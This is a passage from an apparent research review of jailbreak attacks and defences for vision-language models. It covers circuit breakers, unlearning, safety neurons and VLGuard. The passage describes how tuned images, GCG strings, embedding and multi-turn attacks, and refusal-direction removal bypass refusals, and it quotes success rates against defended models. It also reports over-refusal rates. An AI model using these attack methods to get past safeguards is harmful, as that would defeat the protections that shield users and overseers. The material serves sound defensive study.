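| Study and model | Original backbone, text | Multimodal model, text | Multimodal model, blank image | Multimodal model, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
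| Luo and colleagues, text jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5 | 92.7 | not tested | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Liu, Shang and colleagues, plain requests on LLaVA-1.5 | not tested | 1.9 | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, descriptions of guns on LLaVA-1.6 | 47.5 | 48.1 | not tested | 98.1 |

Liu, Shang and colleagues describe their text-only results as those of the backbone, but they measured these results on the multimodal model, after its visual training. That model gave unsafe replies to only 1.9% of the plain text requests, so visual training can't have raised the rate by more than 1.9 points. Adding a blank image raised it by 55 points, and replacing the blank image with a photograph added less than five points more.

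Xu and colleagues measured the effect of training directly by comparing each original backbone with its multimodal version on captions of seven kinds of harmful content. The largest drop in success rate across the three models was 2.9 points. Even InstructBLIP, whose backbone stays frozen during visual training, differed from its supposed backbone by up to 2.5 points, so differences of this size may be due to measurement.

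Visual training can also weaken a model's general ability. Liu, Shang and colleagues cite a test of general conversation in which the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 6.57 and the LLaVA model built on it scored 5.92, lower than the smaller Vicuna. Despite this loss, these models seem to have kept most of their refusals of harmful text.

The two causes may still interact. LLaVA's visual training consists largely of examples in which someone asks about a picture and gets a helpful answer. This could teach the model to answer whenever there is a picture, even if its behaviour on text alone stays the same. A blank image would then weaken its refusals, and the text-only comparison wouldn't reveal that the training was responsible.

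InstructBLIP's backbone was frozen, so it couldn't have learned such a habit, but the model also failed on pictures. It avoided harmful output on 39.3% of captions about guns and 0.8% of pictures of them. Refusals can therefore fail without any change to the backbone's weights. The module connecting the vision encoder to the backbone could still have learned to produce vectors that prompt a description, as the Spanish experiment in an earlier section suggested.

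Newer models comply far less often. Wei and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's multimodal models on the HADES requests, with pictures that included printed keywords. With no added defence, the attack succeeded on 14.9% of requests for Qwen2-VL, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5. They don't report text-only rates for these models, but the pictures can't have added more than 2.4 points to Qwen3-VL's rate. So adding images to a language model doesn't have to cause a large loss of refusals, and safety training that includes pictures is one way to prevent it.

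## Circuit breakers trained on text and tested against images

Safety training that covers images needs examples with images, and nobody can collect examples of every attack. But images and text pass through the same layers of the backbone, so a defence that acts on the hidden states in those layers might protect against both kinds of attack after training on text alone.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. This defence retrains a model so that the hidden states that would normally lead to a harmful answer lead to nonsense or a refusal instead. They included images in the training when they tried it on a multimodal model, but Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, trained it on text alone. Their best attack images worked on about 70% of requests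 against the undefended model and 10% or fewer against the defended one.

### How the training works

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still write harmful answers, and nothing else stops an attack that gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to stop the model while it is producing the harmful answer.

The training uses two collections of data. One contains harmful text, and the other contains ordinary conversations, along with harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Let h(x) be the original model's hidden state for a text x at some chosen layer, and h′(x) the retrained model's state at the same layer. On harmful text, the training minimises

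max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x)))

and on ordinary text it minimises

‖h(x) − h′(x)‖

The first term turns harmful states until they are at right angles to the originals, and the second keeps ordinary states where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

Suppose a harmful text gives the original model the state (3, 4). The retrained model starts with the same state, so the cosine between the two states and the first term of the loss are both 1. If training moves the state to (4, −3), the cosine and the term both fall to 0. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), leaves the term at 0 because the formula treats negative cosines as zero. For an ordinary text, any movement away from the original state increases the loss.

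Neither term specifies what the model should write after a diversion, and the reply often turns into gibberish.

Harmful training text is harder to choose for a model that already refuses harmful requests, because those requests would mostly produce the hidden states of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept the harmful answers. They retrained the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 in 20 minutes on one graphics processor. When they gave the retrained model the opening of a harmful answer to continue, its hidden states diverged sharply from the original model's before it generated any text.

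Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model. One attack tuned a soft prompt, which is the closest thing to an image that a text-only model can receive. Its success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 and from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral.

### Why text training might cover images

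Zou and colleagues argue that the defence doesn't depend on the type of attack, because a model uses the same internal states to write a harmful answer whatever prompted it. The way multimodal models generate text gives this argument some support. Once the backbone has begun an answer, it reads its own words back as token embeddings, and each token has the same embedding whether the jailbreak was an image or text.

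But each hidden state also depends on everything earlier in the sequence, including the image, and even a blank image shifts LLaVA's states away from those for text alone. An image might therefore still lead the model to a harmful answer through states that the training never changed.

Even when the input remains text, changing its format can weaken the diversion. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compared how far circuit breakers move the hidden state for a harmful text and for altered versions of it. For the version the defence handled worst, the state moved on average 63% as far as for the original, or 49% by cosine distance. A smaller shift may still disrupt the answer, but it gives an attacker more opportunity to bypass the defence.

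*The Alignment Curse* (2026) gives a condition under which a text defence would also cover another kind of input, in this case speech. Suppose the model gives an unsafe reply to text with probability at most ε. Let δ be the KL divergence between the model's representations of speech and of text, which is 0 when their distributions are identical. Then, by a standard inequality,

P(unsafe reply to speech) ≤ ε + √(δ/2)

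The same reasoning would apply to images. If ε is 1% and δ is 0.0002, the bound is 2%, so the text defence would carry over almost completely. If δ is 0.02, the bound is 11%, and if δ is 2 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. An attacker can tune inputs to make δ large. The paper acknowledges this for audio and leaves it to future experiments to test whether text defences carry over.

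### The first image test

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on LLaVA-NeXT with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral language model. They froze the vision encoder and the projector and retrained part of the language model, alternating between text and photographs paired with harmful requests and answers. The model therefore learned from image embeddings, but none of the photographs was adversarial.

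The test set had 133 harmful requests, each with an image. The researchers had access to the model's weights and tuned the images within a limit on how far each pixel could change. People then judged the replies. The table shows how many requests the model complied with, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Original images | Tuned images |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 103 | 121 |
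| Written safety instruction | 16 | 128 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 19 |

The written instruction to refuse harmful questions worked well until someone tuned the image, but was useless after that. Circuit breakers worked much better against tuned images, with the model complying with 14.3% of requests, compared with 91.0% for the undefended model. They hardly changed the model's scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding.

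The tuning still raised the number of successes on the defended model from 3 to 19. It added only 18 on the undefended model, because that model already complied with most of the requests. Much of the gap between 121 and 19 therefore comes from requests that had worked on the undefended model without any tuning.

This experiment shows that changing only the backbone can protect against tuned images. Because the training included images, we can't tell whether training on text alone would have been enough.

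### Tuning a picture through a tokenizer

Rando and colleagues tested text-only training on Chameleon, which they describe as the only open family of early-fusion models at the time. Its tokenizer rounds each part of an image to an entry in a fixed codebook, so a slight change to a pixel normally leaves every token unchanged. Attackers therefore can't use the gradient to tune an image in the usual way.

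The researchers therefore replaced the rounding step with a small network that imitates it smoothly. They tried two versions. In one, the network gives every token k a weight pₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the backbone receives the blend

∑ₖ pₖE(k)

where E(k) is the embedding of token k. In the other, the network outputs a vector directly, and the vector need not be a blend of tokens. A picture tuned through the first network is called a token-blend image here, and one tuned through the second a free-vector image.

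Both kinds jailbroke the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on at least 70% of requests when the researchers made a separate image for each request. GCG, the text attack, succeeded on 64% and, by their estimate, took nearly three times as much computation. Earlier experiments had found that images had an advantage over text in attacks on projector models. These results show the same advantage in a model that turns images into tokens, at least while the smooth network was in place.

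### What the defence did to each attack

Rando and colleagues then trained circuit breakers on text and repeated the attacks. For the attacks on individual requests, they tuned new images and strings against the defended model. They also tuned single images and strings on 20 requests and tried them on the 80 test requests, which they had not used for tuning. The table converts their percentages into counts, and its last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate on the defended model.

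| Attack | Successes out of 80, undefended | Successes out of 80, defended | Range for the defended rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0–6.8 |
| Token-blend image for each request | 57 | 0 | 0–4.5 |
| Free-vector image for each request | 56 | 3 | 0.8–10.6 |
| GCG string for each request | 51 | 8 | 4.4–18.8 |
| One token-blend image for all requests | 41 | 1 | 0–6.8 |
| One free-vector image for all requests | 58 | 8 | 4.4–18.8 |
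| One GCG string for all requests | 37 | 1 | 0–6.8 |

The drops are far too large to be chance. Text training clearly did something to the model's response to images.

The exact rates are much less certain. An attack that worked on 4% of requests would have about a 4% chance (0.96⁸⁰) of no successes in 80, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate near 4%. The difference between 0 successes for token-blend images and 8 for GCG is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 3 for free-vector images and 8 for GCG could easily be. If those two attacks were equally effective, 11 successes would split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

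The text attack GCG got past the defence most often when each request had its own attack. When one attack had to work for all requests, the free-vector image was the most successful; it succeeded 8 times and GCG once. These results therefore don't show that the defence works better against images than against text.

The free-vector results also suggest that the attacks on individual requests were weak. One image tuned on other requests succeeded on 8 of the 80 requests, while images tuned separately for each request succeeded on only 3. So for at least five requests, a working image existed but the search for that request didn't find it. Random variation in the replies or mistakes by the judges may explain some of this gap, but the two attacks did about equally well on the undefended model, with 58 successes for the shared image and 56 for the separate ones.

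### How the attack and the scoring affect the result

Rando and colleagues kept the same objective when they attacked the defended model, tuning each image to make the model begin with a compliant phrase. That is usually enough when a model's only protection is to refuse at the start, but circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the answer after that point. An attack designed for this defence would have to keep the whole answer intact, and the experiment didn't include one.

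The researchers also scored the defended model differently. It often produced gibberish full of special characters, which the automatic judges sometimes wrongly counted as a successful jailbreak, so the researchers excluded any of its replies with more than 15 such characters. They were right to discard gibberish, but this rule could also have excluded a harmful answer containing code or formulas. They don't report the success rates without it.

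Many replies were neither refusals nor successful jailbreaks. With token-blend images for each request, the defended model refused 53 times, never complied, and gave 27 replies that were neither. With GCG, it gave 42 such replies. Some of these may have been harmless answers, but many were probably gibberish.

Rando and colleagues trained the defence without pictures and don't report how well the defended Chameleon answers harmless questions about photographs. If it also produced gibberish when shown an unusual but innocent picture, the attacks' low success rates would partly reflect damage to its vision. Zou and colleagues' defended LLaVA-NeXT kept its scores on image tests, but they had included ordinary pictures in its training to preserve its normal behaviour on them.

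Circuit breakers can make a model refuse harmless text requests substantially more often. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 harmless requests from real conversations. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an independent check released a few days after the models, found a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests written to look suspicious.

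Readers debated the difference on the forum LessWrong, under the title *breaking circuit breakers*. One participant suggested that the defended model reacts to words such as "illegal". For example, it refused to help someone with Covid who asked how to get treatment without breaking the law. Another replied that this can't be the full explanation, because the model also refuses harmful requests that contain no such words, including requests in French.

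Both tests used ordinary requests, so they measure the defence's drawbacks for users better than its robustness. But they make the attack results harder to interpret, because a model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more often. More frequent refusal could explain little of the change on Chameleon, which, without any attack, refused 62 of the 80 harmful requests before the defence and 65 after it. Rando and colleagues also describe the original Chameleon as overcautious, since it often refuses harmless instructions.

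It is still unknown whether the result holds for other model families. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacked a different model, built on Llama 2, that also uses discrete image tokens. Images tuned against the tokenizer alone reliably changed the model's captions. The defence was to retrain the tokenizer and leave the language model unchanged. Discrete tokens therefore don't prevent image attacks on this model either, but the experiment did not test whether a text-trained change to the language model would stop them.

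### Rounding, perplexity and the missing refusal direction

The researchers then removed the smooth network and restored Chameleon's real tokenizer. On the model without circuit breakers, successes with free-vector images fell from 56 of 80 to none, while 38 of the 57 successes with token-blend images remained.

Any picture uploaded to an ordinary copy of Chameleon goes through the real tokenizer, so free-vector images are no threat there. They are closer to soft prompts, because they work only for an attacker who can change how the model reads pictures. The falls from 56 to 3 and from 58 to 8 measure protection against that kind of attacker. Token-blend images are the more realistic test, but the researchers kept the smooth network in place when they measured 0 successes out of 80. The success rate for uploaded pictures was probably also close to zero.

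This rounding is similar to converting image embeddings to text, except that the model's own tokenizer does it. Token-blend images still worked fairly well after rounding, perhaps because the tuning already mixed real tokens. Each rounded picture is a sequence of 1,024 entries from the model's vocabulary, and these sequences jailbroke the model on 38 requests. But nobody could type such a sequence, because its entries represent patches of a picture.

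Image and text attacks also differed in perplexity, which measures how improbable a sequence of tokens is under a model. GCG strings made for individual requests raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51. Compared with harmless pictures attached to the same requests, tuned token-blend images lowered it by 1.14 and tuned free-vector images by 1.21. A check for improbable text would miss these images. It might also miss some text attacks, because a GCG string tuned on ten requests raised perplexity by only 0.14.

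The third difference is that Rando and colleagues could find a direction responsible for refusals using text inputs, but not using images. They used a method by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that compares hidden states to find a single such direction, then removes it as the model runs. After they removed a direction found from 20 text requests, the undefended Chameleon complied with 65 of the 80 test requests, more than under any image or string.

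They mention this failure only in a footnote, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it. The failure may be specific to Chameleon or to this method. Wei and colleagues did find such a direction in LLaVA, using requests with pictures.

A direction found from text may also work on image inputs. Xiao and colleagues derived internal directions from harmful text that Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 reliably refused, then transferred them to image inputs. At some layers, these directions affected risky combinations of image and text more than harmless questions about pictures, so they did more than increase refusals equally for all inputs.

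Circuit breakers divert the internal states associated with harmful answers, so they don't need a single refusal direction. That may be why they worked on Chameleon's image inputs even though the search for such a direction failed. When the researchers removed the refusal direction found from text, circuit breakers reduced the number of successful attacks from 65 to 4.

### The same images on other models

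Rando and colleagues tuned images on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon and then tested them on two other models. The images succeeded on none of the 80 requests with the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. With a LLaVA-1.6 model that has a Llama 3 backbone, they succeeded on 8 requests, compared with 7 without an attack.

GCG strings did better on the LLaVA model. The best one succeeded on 33 requests, but another succeeded on only 6, fewer than with no attack. On the larger Chameleon, the best string succeeded on 5 requests. That model refused 79 of the 80 requests when no string was added, so it was a difficult target for any attack.

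Free-vector images fail even on the original model when it uses its real tokenizer, so their failure on other models is unsurprising. The token-blend images are more informative because they kept much of their effect after rounding on the model they were made for, but still didn't transfer.

Chameleon has no separate projector, so a mismatch between projectors can't explain why the attack failed on the larger model in its family. Turning an attack into discrete tokens evidently isn't enough to make it transfer. A sequence of 1,024 image tokens allows much more freedom than a 20-token string to find a solution that works on only one model, which fits the explanation Schaeffer and colleagues proposed.

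### Stronger attacks on embeddings and text

Attacks that directly tune the backbone's input vectors are the hardest test of the argument that circuit breakers cover every kind of input. Zou and colleagues tried such attacks and reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7%. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-evaluated the defended models and found them considerably weaker against these attacks than those figures suggest. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) still cites Schwinn and Geisler's result as showing that stronger embedding attacks tuned for each input break circuit breakers.

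The same paper also reports a test in which the defence held. The researchers built models that hid an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. A fixed change to the hidden states recovered 99% of the ability, but it recovered none after the researchers added circuit breakers. That change was worked out in advance, so it was much easier to resist than an attacker who keeps adjusting the input until it works.

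*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that unrestricted embedding attacks almost always succeed against every defence it compared. The researchers could distinguish the defences only by limiting the attacker to changing a small share of the numbers in each vector. The unrestricted attacks succeeded with small, well-placed changes that barely altered the length or direction of the original vectors.

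Zou and colleagues partly anticipated this objection when they described the embedding attack as unrealistically strong for a language model. The attack is more realistic for a multimodal model, because an outsider can influence the input vectors through an image. A successful soft prompt doesn't prove that a successful image exists, but it shows that some inputs can still produce harmful answers, which contradicts the idea that diverting hidden states protects against any attack.

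Later tests with text also found much higher success rates than the original 3.8% average. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used reinforcement learning to adapt its attacks to the defence and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) led the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation, and an automatic judge counted 54.2% of these attempts as successful. The judge didn't always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they checked five successful attacks by hand. Zou and colleagues had claimed protection only for single-turn conversations, so the multi-turn result shows a limit of the defence more than it contradicts their claim.

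Low scores on a fixed set of tests can be misleading even when the tests are varied. Cygnet, a Llama 3 model that Zou and colleagues defended with circuit breakers and other methods, scored zero in nine of their ten conditions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion said someone jailbroke it within three hours. Another participant argued that a defence should be judged by how much extra work it creates for an attacker. By that standard, circuit breakers could be worthwhile even though a determined attacker can defeat them.

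These stronger attacks used text or embeddings, so we can't infer from them how often images would defeat a text-trained defence. To measure that, researchers would need to tune images against the defended model with an objective suited to circuit breakers, and run them through the model's real image processing. They would also need to check that the defended model can still answer harmless questions about images.

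## Safety training in one modality, tested in the other

Circuit breakers trained on text made Chameleon much harder to jailbreak with images. Researchers have also tried other kinds of safety training across modalities, including testing whether training on images protects against text jailbreaks. The results depend on whether the training targets harmful answers or harmful requests, and on whether anyone tunes an attack against the trained model.

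### Unlearning harmful answers from text

Unlearning removes a particular behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used it to make two LLaVA models less likely to write harmful answers. They trained only the backbone, using text alone, and left the vision encoder and the projector unchanged.

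The harmful training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with harmful answers, and the ordinary questions came from TruthfulQA. The training minimised

−0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + D

L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. Because the first term has a minus sign, minimizing the total makes the harmful answer less probable. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, L rises from 0.69 to 4.6 and the total falls by about 2. The second term makes a polite refusal more probable. D is the KL divergence between the original and retrained models' predictions on ordinary questions, and minimizing it keeps those predictions similar.

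The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard marked as unsafe.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5, before | LLaVA-1.5, after | LLaVA-1.6, before | LLaVA-1.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful written requests | 16.2 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 5.9 |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7 | 7.5 | 54.9 | 2.1 |
| Small version of JailBreakV | 37.5 | 1.8 | 40.7 | 1.6 |

Safety training on text reduced the success of image attacks more than it reduced harmful answers to written requests. Three volunteers also judged replies without knowing which model had written them. For LLaVA-1.5, they put the success rate of the Jailbreak in Pieces attack at 92% before training and 7.7% after. Each volunteer read only 252 replies, spread over five models and three test sets, so these percentages are rough.

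Jailbreak in Pieces, described earlier, uses innocent-looking images whose encoder output matches that of a harmful picture. The attack depends only on the encoder, which the text training did not change, so the retrained backbone receives the same vectors as before. The result is good evidence that text training can protect against harmful content in pictures. The JailBreakV result is harder to interpret. In the full collection, 20,000 of the 28,000 cases are text jailbreaks with a picture attached. If the small version has a similar mix, most of the improvement on it comes from text training protecting against text jailbreaks.

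Neither test includes an image tuned through the whole model. An attacker who has the retrained model's weights could tune an image for that model, and low rates on fixed tests don't predict how well such an image would work.

The training hardly affected the models' ability to answer questions about pictures. Accuracy on a standard test went from 68.2% to 68.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.7% to 75.5% for LLaVA-1.6. Answers to ordinary written questions got somewhat worse. Their average score from an automatic scorer, trained to predict which answers people prefer, fell from 0.49 to 0.31 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.25 to 1.20 for LLaVA-1.6. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests that mention something dangerous. A model that has learned to avoid harmful-sounding text might well refuse more of these.

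### Was it the text or the variety?

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried unlearning with pictures. It took 14.7 hours, compared with 2.2 for text unlearning. Afterwards, the attack success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces on LLaVA-1.5 was 28.5%, compared with 7.5% after text unlearning. They conclude that adding pictures to the training brings no benefit.

But the two versions used different harmful requests. The pictures came from FigStep, a small collection of only images of printed text, while the text data covered a much wider range of harms. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to refuse requests from the more varied JailBreakV collection, the rate on Jailbreak in Pieces fell to 7.9%, almost the same as for text unlearning, although the volunteers put it at 19%. The researchers suggest that coverage of different harms matters more than the type of input. To find out whether pictures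 help, they would have to train on the same requests with and without pictures.

Using unlearning instead of ordinary refusal training may also matter. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a model trained only to refuse will usually continue a harmful answer once an attack gets it started, whereas an unlearned model tends to stop. Their argument resembles the one for circuit breakers. In one of their examples, the unlearned model starts to name the objects in a picture and then declines to continue. They report no results for a LLaVA model given ordinary refusal training on text alone, so the protection against pictures could be specific to unlearning.

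### Neurons that respond to both kinds of harm

Each layer of a backbone contains thousands of neurons, each holding a number that changes with the input. If the same few neurons cause a model to refuse both harmful text and harmful pictures, training those neurons might protect against both. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in Qwen3-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Gemma 3.

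The researchers gave each model three kinds of image-and-text pairs: some with the harm mainly in the picture, some with it mainly in the text, and some harmless. They scored each neuron by multiplying its average activity by the size of its effect on the layer's output, then listed the top tenth of each layer for each kind of pair. Neurons on both harmful lists but not on the harmless list counted as shared safety neurons. For example, if neurons 3, 8 and 12 score highly for harmful pictures, 3, 8 and 20 for harmful text, and 3 and 40 for harmless pairs, only neuron 8 counts. The researchers did this in six languages and kept the neurons that English shared with at least one other language.

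A high score shows that a neuron is active when the input is harmful, but not that it causes refusals. To test whether the selected neurons do, Shi and colleagues switched them off in Qwen3-VL. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 31% to 50% when the harm was in the picture and from 20% to 51% when it was in the text. Switching off random neurons in the same layers changed these rates by less than three points. Accuracy on two tests of general ability changed by less than one point with the selected neurons off, so the model was not broadly damaged. As a group, the selected neurons help prevent harmful replies to both kinds of input.

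The researchers then trained only these neurons, about 0.03% of each model's parameters, on English safety examples. The table compares this with training an equal number of random neurons and with training the whole model on the same data. It gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply, averaged over ten languages.

| Model and location of the harm | Before | Random neurons | Whole model | Selected neurons |
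|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, picture | 30.7 | 19.3 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, text | 19.6 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, picture | 23.6 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, text | 16.2 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3, picture | 30.1 | 17.7 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3, text | 29.3 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Training the selected neurons worked best every time. But training randomly chosen neurons produced 49% to 63% of that reduction, so roughly half the benefit came from the safety data, not from the choice of neurons.

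The training examples contained pictures as well as text, so the experiment doesn't show that text-only training protects against images. The protection did carry over from English to other languages, including four that the researchers hadn't used to choose the neurons. In those four, Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate fell from 35% to 13% for harmful pictures and from 21% to 8.5% for harmful text.

After training limited to a few neurons, Gemma refused 20 of 218 harmless questions about pictures, up from 4, while Qwen refused 14, down from 15. Training the whole Gemma model raised its refusals to 19, so the limit didn't prevent the increase. Qwen also refused 4 of 300 harmless written requests designed to look suspicious, up from none. On FigStep, one of the safety tests, Qwen's unsafe rate fell from 7.2% to 0.6%. None of the safety tests used an attack tuned against the trained models.

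### Testing the neurons one at a time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used a stricter definition of a safety neuron, which required each neuron to affect refusals on its own. They looked for such neurons in ten multimodal models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

They first trained a simple classifier to use a model's internal activity to distinguish harmful requests that it refused from harmless ones that it answered. This narrowed about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates. They then replaced each candidate's value with its average on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model became to start its reply with a refusal. A candidate passed only if the drop was unusually large compared with the effect of changing 300 other neurons in the same way.

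A model can sometimes compensate for a disabled neuron by using others, and a single search would miss these backup neurons. Li and colleagues therefore held the neurons they had found at their average activations on harmless inputs and searched again, for three rounds in all. In Qwen2.5-VL, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

The search found between 48 and 130 neurons in each model when it used harmful text. Disabling them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different collection. When the search used harmful pictures, each paired with the same neutral instruction, it found at most nine neurons per model, and none in two of them. Finding none is uninformative for one of those two, GLM-4.1V, because that model refused only 5.7% of the pictures to begin with. Disabling the picture neurons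 lowered refusals by up to 40 points on similar pictures but by no more than 6.3 points on pictures from other sources, so these neurons may respond to features peculiar to the pictures used in the search.

The neurons found with text also affected refusals of pictures. When the researchers disabled them and showed the models new harmful pictures with the neutral instruction, refusals fell by about 20 points on average. Disabling the picture neurons in the same test changed refusals by anywhere from −7 to +24 points. So the models seem to use some of the same neurons to refuse both kinds of input, and the shared-backbone argument depends on this.

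But these neurons can only help if a picture activates them. The models refused 10% to 93% of natural harmful pictures with the neutral instruction, compared with 62% to 100% of pictures containing harmful words. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 58% of the natural pictures and 89% of the pictures with words. A refusal mechanism learned from text apparently works better on pictures that contain text.

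It is also less certain that the text neurons cause refusals in every model. Disabling them sometimes removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", but a judge still counted the reply as a refusal. In one model, the change in the judged refusal rate was only 9% as large as the change in the rate of stock phrases, so the neurons there mostly control how a refusal is worded.

Li and colleagues also removed directions from Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states. With text, the effect on refusals levelled off after five directions, while with pictures it kept growing up to 50. They take this as evidence that text safety is concentrated in a few directions and picture safety is spread over many. The evidence for text is weak, because removing the five text directions lowered refusals by only five points, while disabling the text neurons lowered them by 21 in a different test. The effect may have levelled off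 so early because the chosen directions had little to do with refusing.

The two neuron studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they selected neurons differently. Shi and colleagues chose neurons that were active on both kinds of harm and tested them as a group. They could therefore include a neuron even if disabling it alone made no difference, whereas Li and colleagues would have rejected it.

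Li and colleagues conclude that protecting models against harmful pictures will probably require training directly on visual inputs. The unlearning result seems to conflict with this, since training on text greatly reduced harmful answers to pictures. One possible explanation is that a picture can fail to activate the neurons that trigger refusals, but a model that has undergone unlearning still can't write the harmful answer.

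### Training on pictures, testing on text

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, introduced VLGuard, a collection of safety examples that all include a picture. Before using it, they measured how well existing multimodal models refuse harmful text with no picture, and compared each model with the original language model it was built on.

The table's first three columns give the percentage of harmful requests the model didn't refuse, and the last gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered. The requests in the last two columns come from XSTest, which pairs dangerous questions with harmless ones that use the same words, such as a question about shooting a photograph. The text attack in the second column adds an instruction to begin the reply agreeably.

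| Model | Plain harmful requests | With a simple text attack | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, built on it | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on it | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

For LLaVA on plain requests, the increase is about three points, which agrees with the small effects of visual training reported in an earlier section. The increase is 17 points for the harmful XSTest requests, and 19 points for MiniGPT-v2 on plain requests, so visual training can do more damage than it did in those earlier tests. Visual training also made the models more willing to answer harmless requests, so part of the change looks like a general tendency to answer whatever the user asks.

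Zong and colleagues found some harmful content in LLaVA's visual training data, including 247 examples that Llama Guard marked as unsafe. Removing these examples and retraining lowered the rate on the harmful XSTest requests from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%, so harmful examples in the data explain only a small part of the loss.

VLGuard's training set has 2,000 pictures, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless. Each harmful picture comes with one instruction and a reply that explains why the picture is unsafe. Each harmless picture comes with a safe instruction and a reply that follows it, and an unsafe instruction and a reply that declines it. Zong and colleagues either fine-tuned existing models on these examples or mixed the examples into the original visual training, then tested the models on the text requests above as well as on pictures. They report that the models effectively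 rejected unsafe instructions, that the success rates of several attacks fell close to zero in many cases, and that helpfulness hardly suffered.

Even a large improvement on text wouldn't show that learning about harmful pictures protects against harmful text. In about half of VLGuard's unsafe examples, the written instruction is harmful and the picture is harmless. A model can learn directly from those examples to refuse harmful text. Training only on the 977 harmful pictures, paired with harmless instructions, and then testing on text would separate the two effects.

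Zong and colleagues report only on black-box attacks, which don't use the model's weights. A model that resists FigStep, one of their tests, has learned to treat requests printed in an image more like typed ones. This is little evidence that it would resist images of tuned noise, which needn't contain a request.

### Risks that appear only in combination

A picture and a question can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, someone who feels very cold might upload a photograph of a fire and ask for the warmest place to put their hands. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares how models handle such cases and openly harmful inputs. Existing models that did well on some tests of explicit harm, such as FigStep and VLGuard, still gave unsafe replies in between 30% and more than 64% of the cases where the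 risk came from the combination.

This suggests that a shared backbone does not guarantee a shared defence. The models could already refuse harmful requests, and both parts of the input passed through the same backbone, but the models often failed to recognise that the combination was dangerous.

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, trained models specifically on combined risks. They wrote two prompts for each of 700 photographs, one harmless and one that became dangerous only with the picture. Fine-tuning on these 1,400 examples raised the share of safe replies on SIUO, a separate set of combined risks, from 26% to 70% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 13% to 74% for LLaVA-1.5. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 7.0% and 6.3%, respectively. Pragma-VL, a much more resource-intensive training method, reached 61% safe replies on Qwen2.5-VL, but the model refused 42%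 of harmless requests.

Refusing too much is a particular danger with combined risks, because the model has to guess what the user intends. Deng and colleagues gave a model existing notes on the intention behind each request, some of which assumed harmful motives that neither the picture nor the text supported. The share of replies that opened with a refusal rose from 13% to 45%, and the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25% to 12%. With notes based only on what the picture and text supported, 42% of replies were both safe and helpful, and 12% opened with a refusal. They then trained a model to imitate replies guided by these better notes, without showing it the notes. On two collections of combined risks, its share of safe and helpful replies rose from 43.9% to 53.5%.

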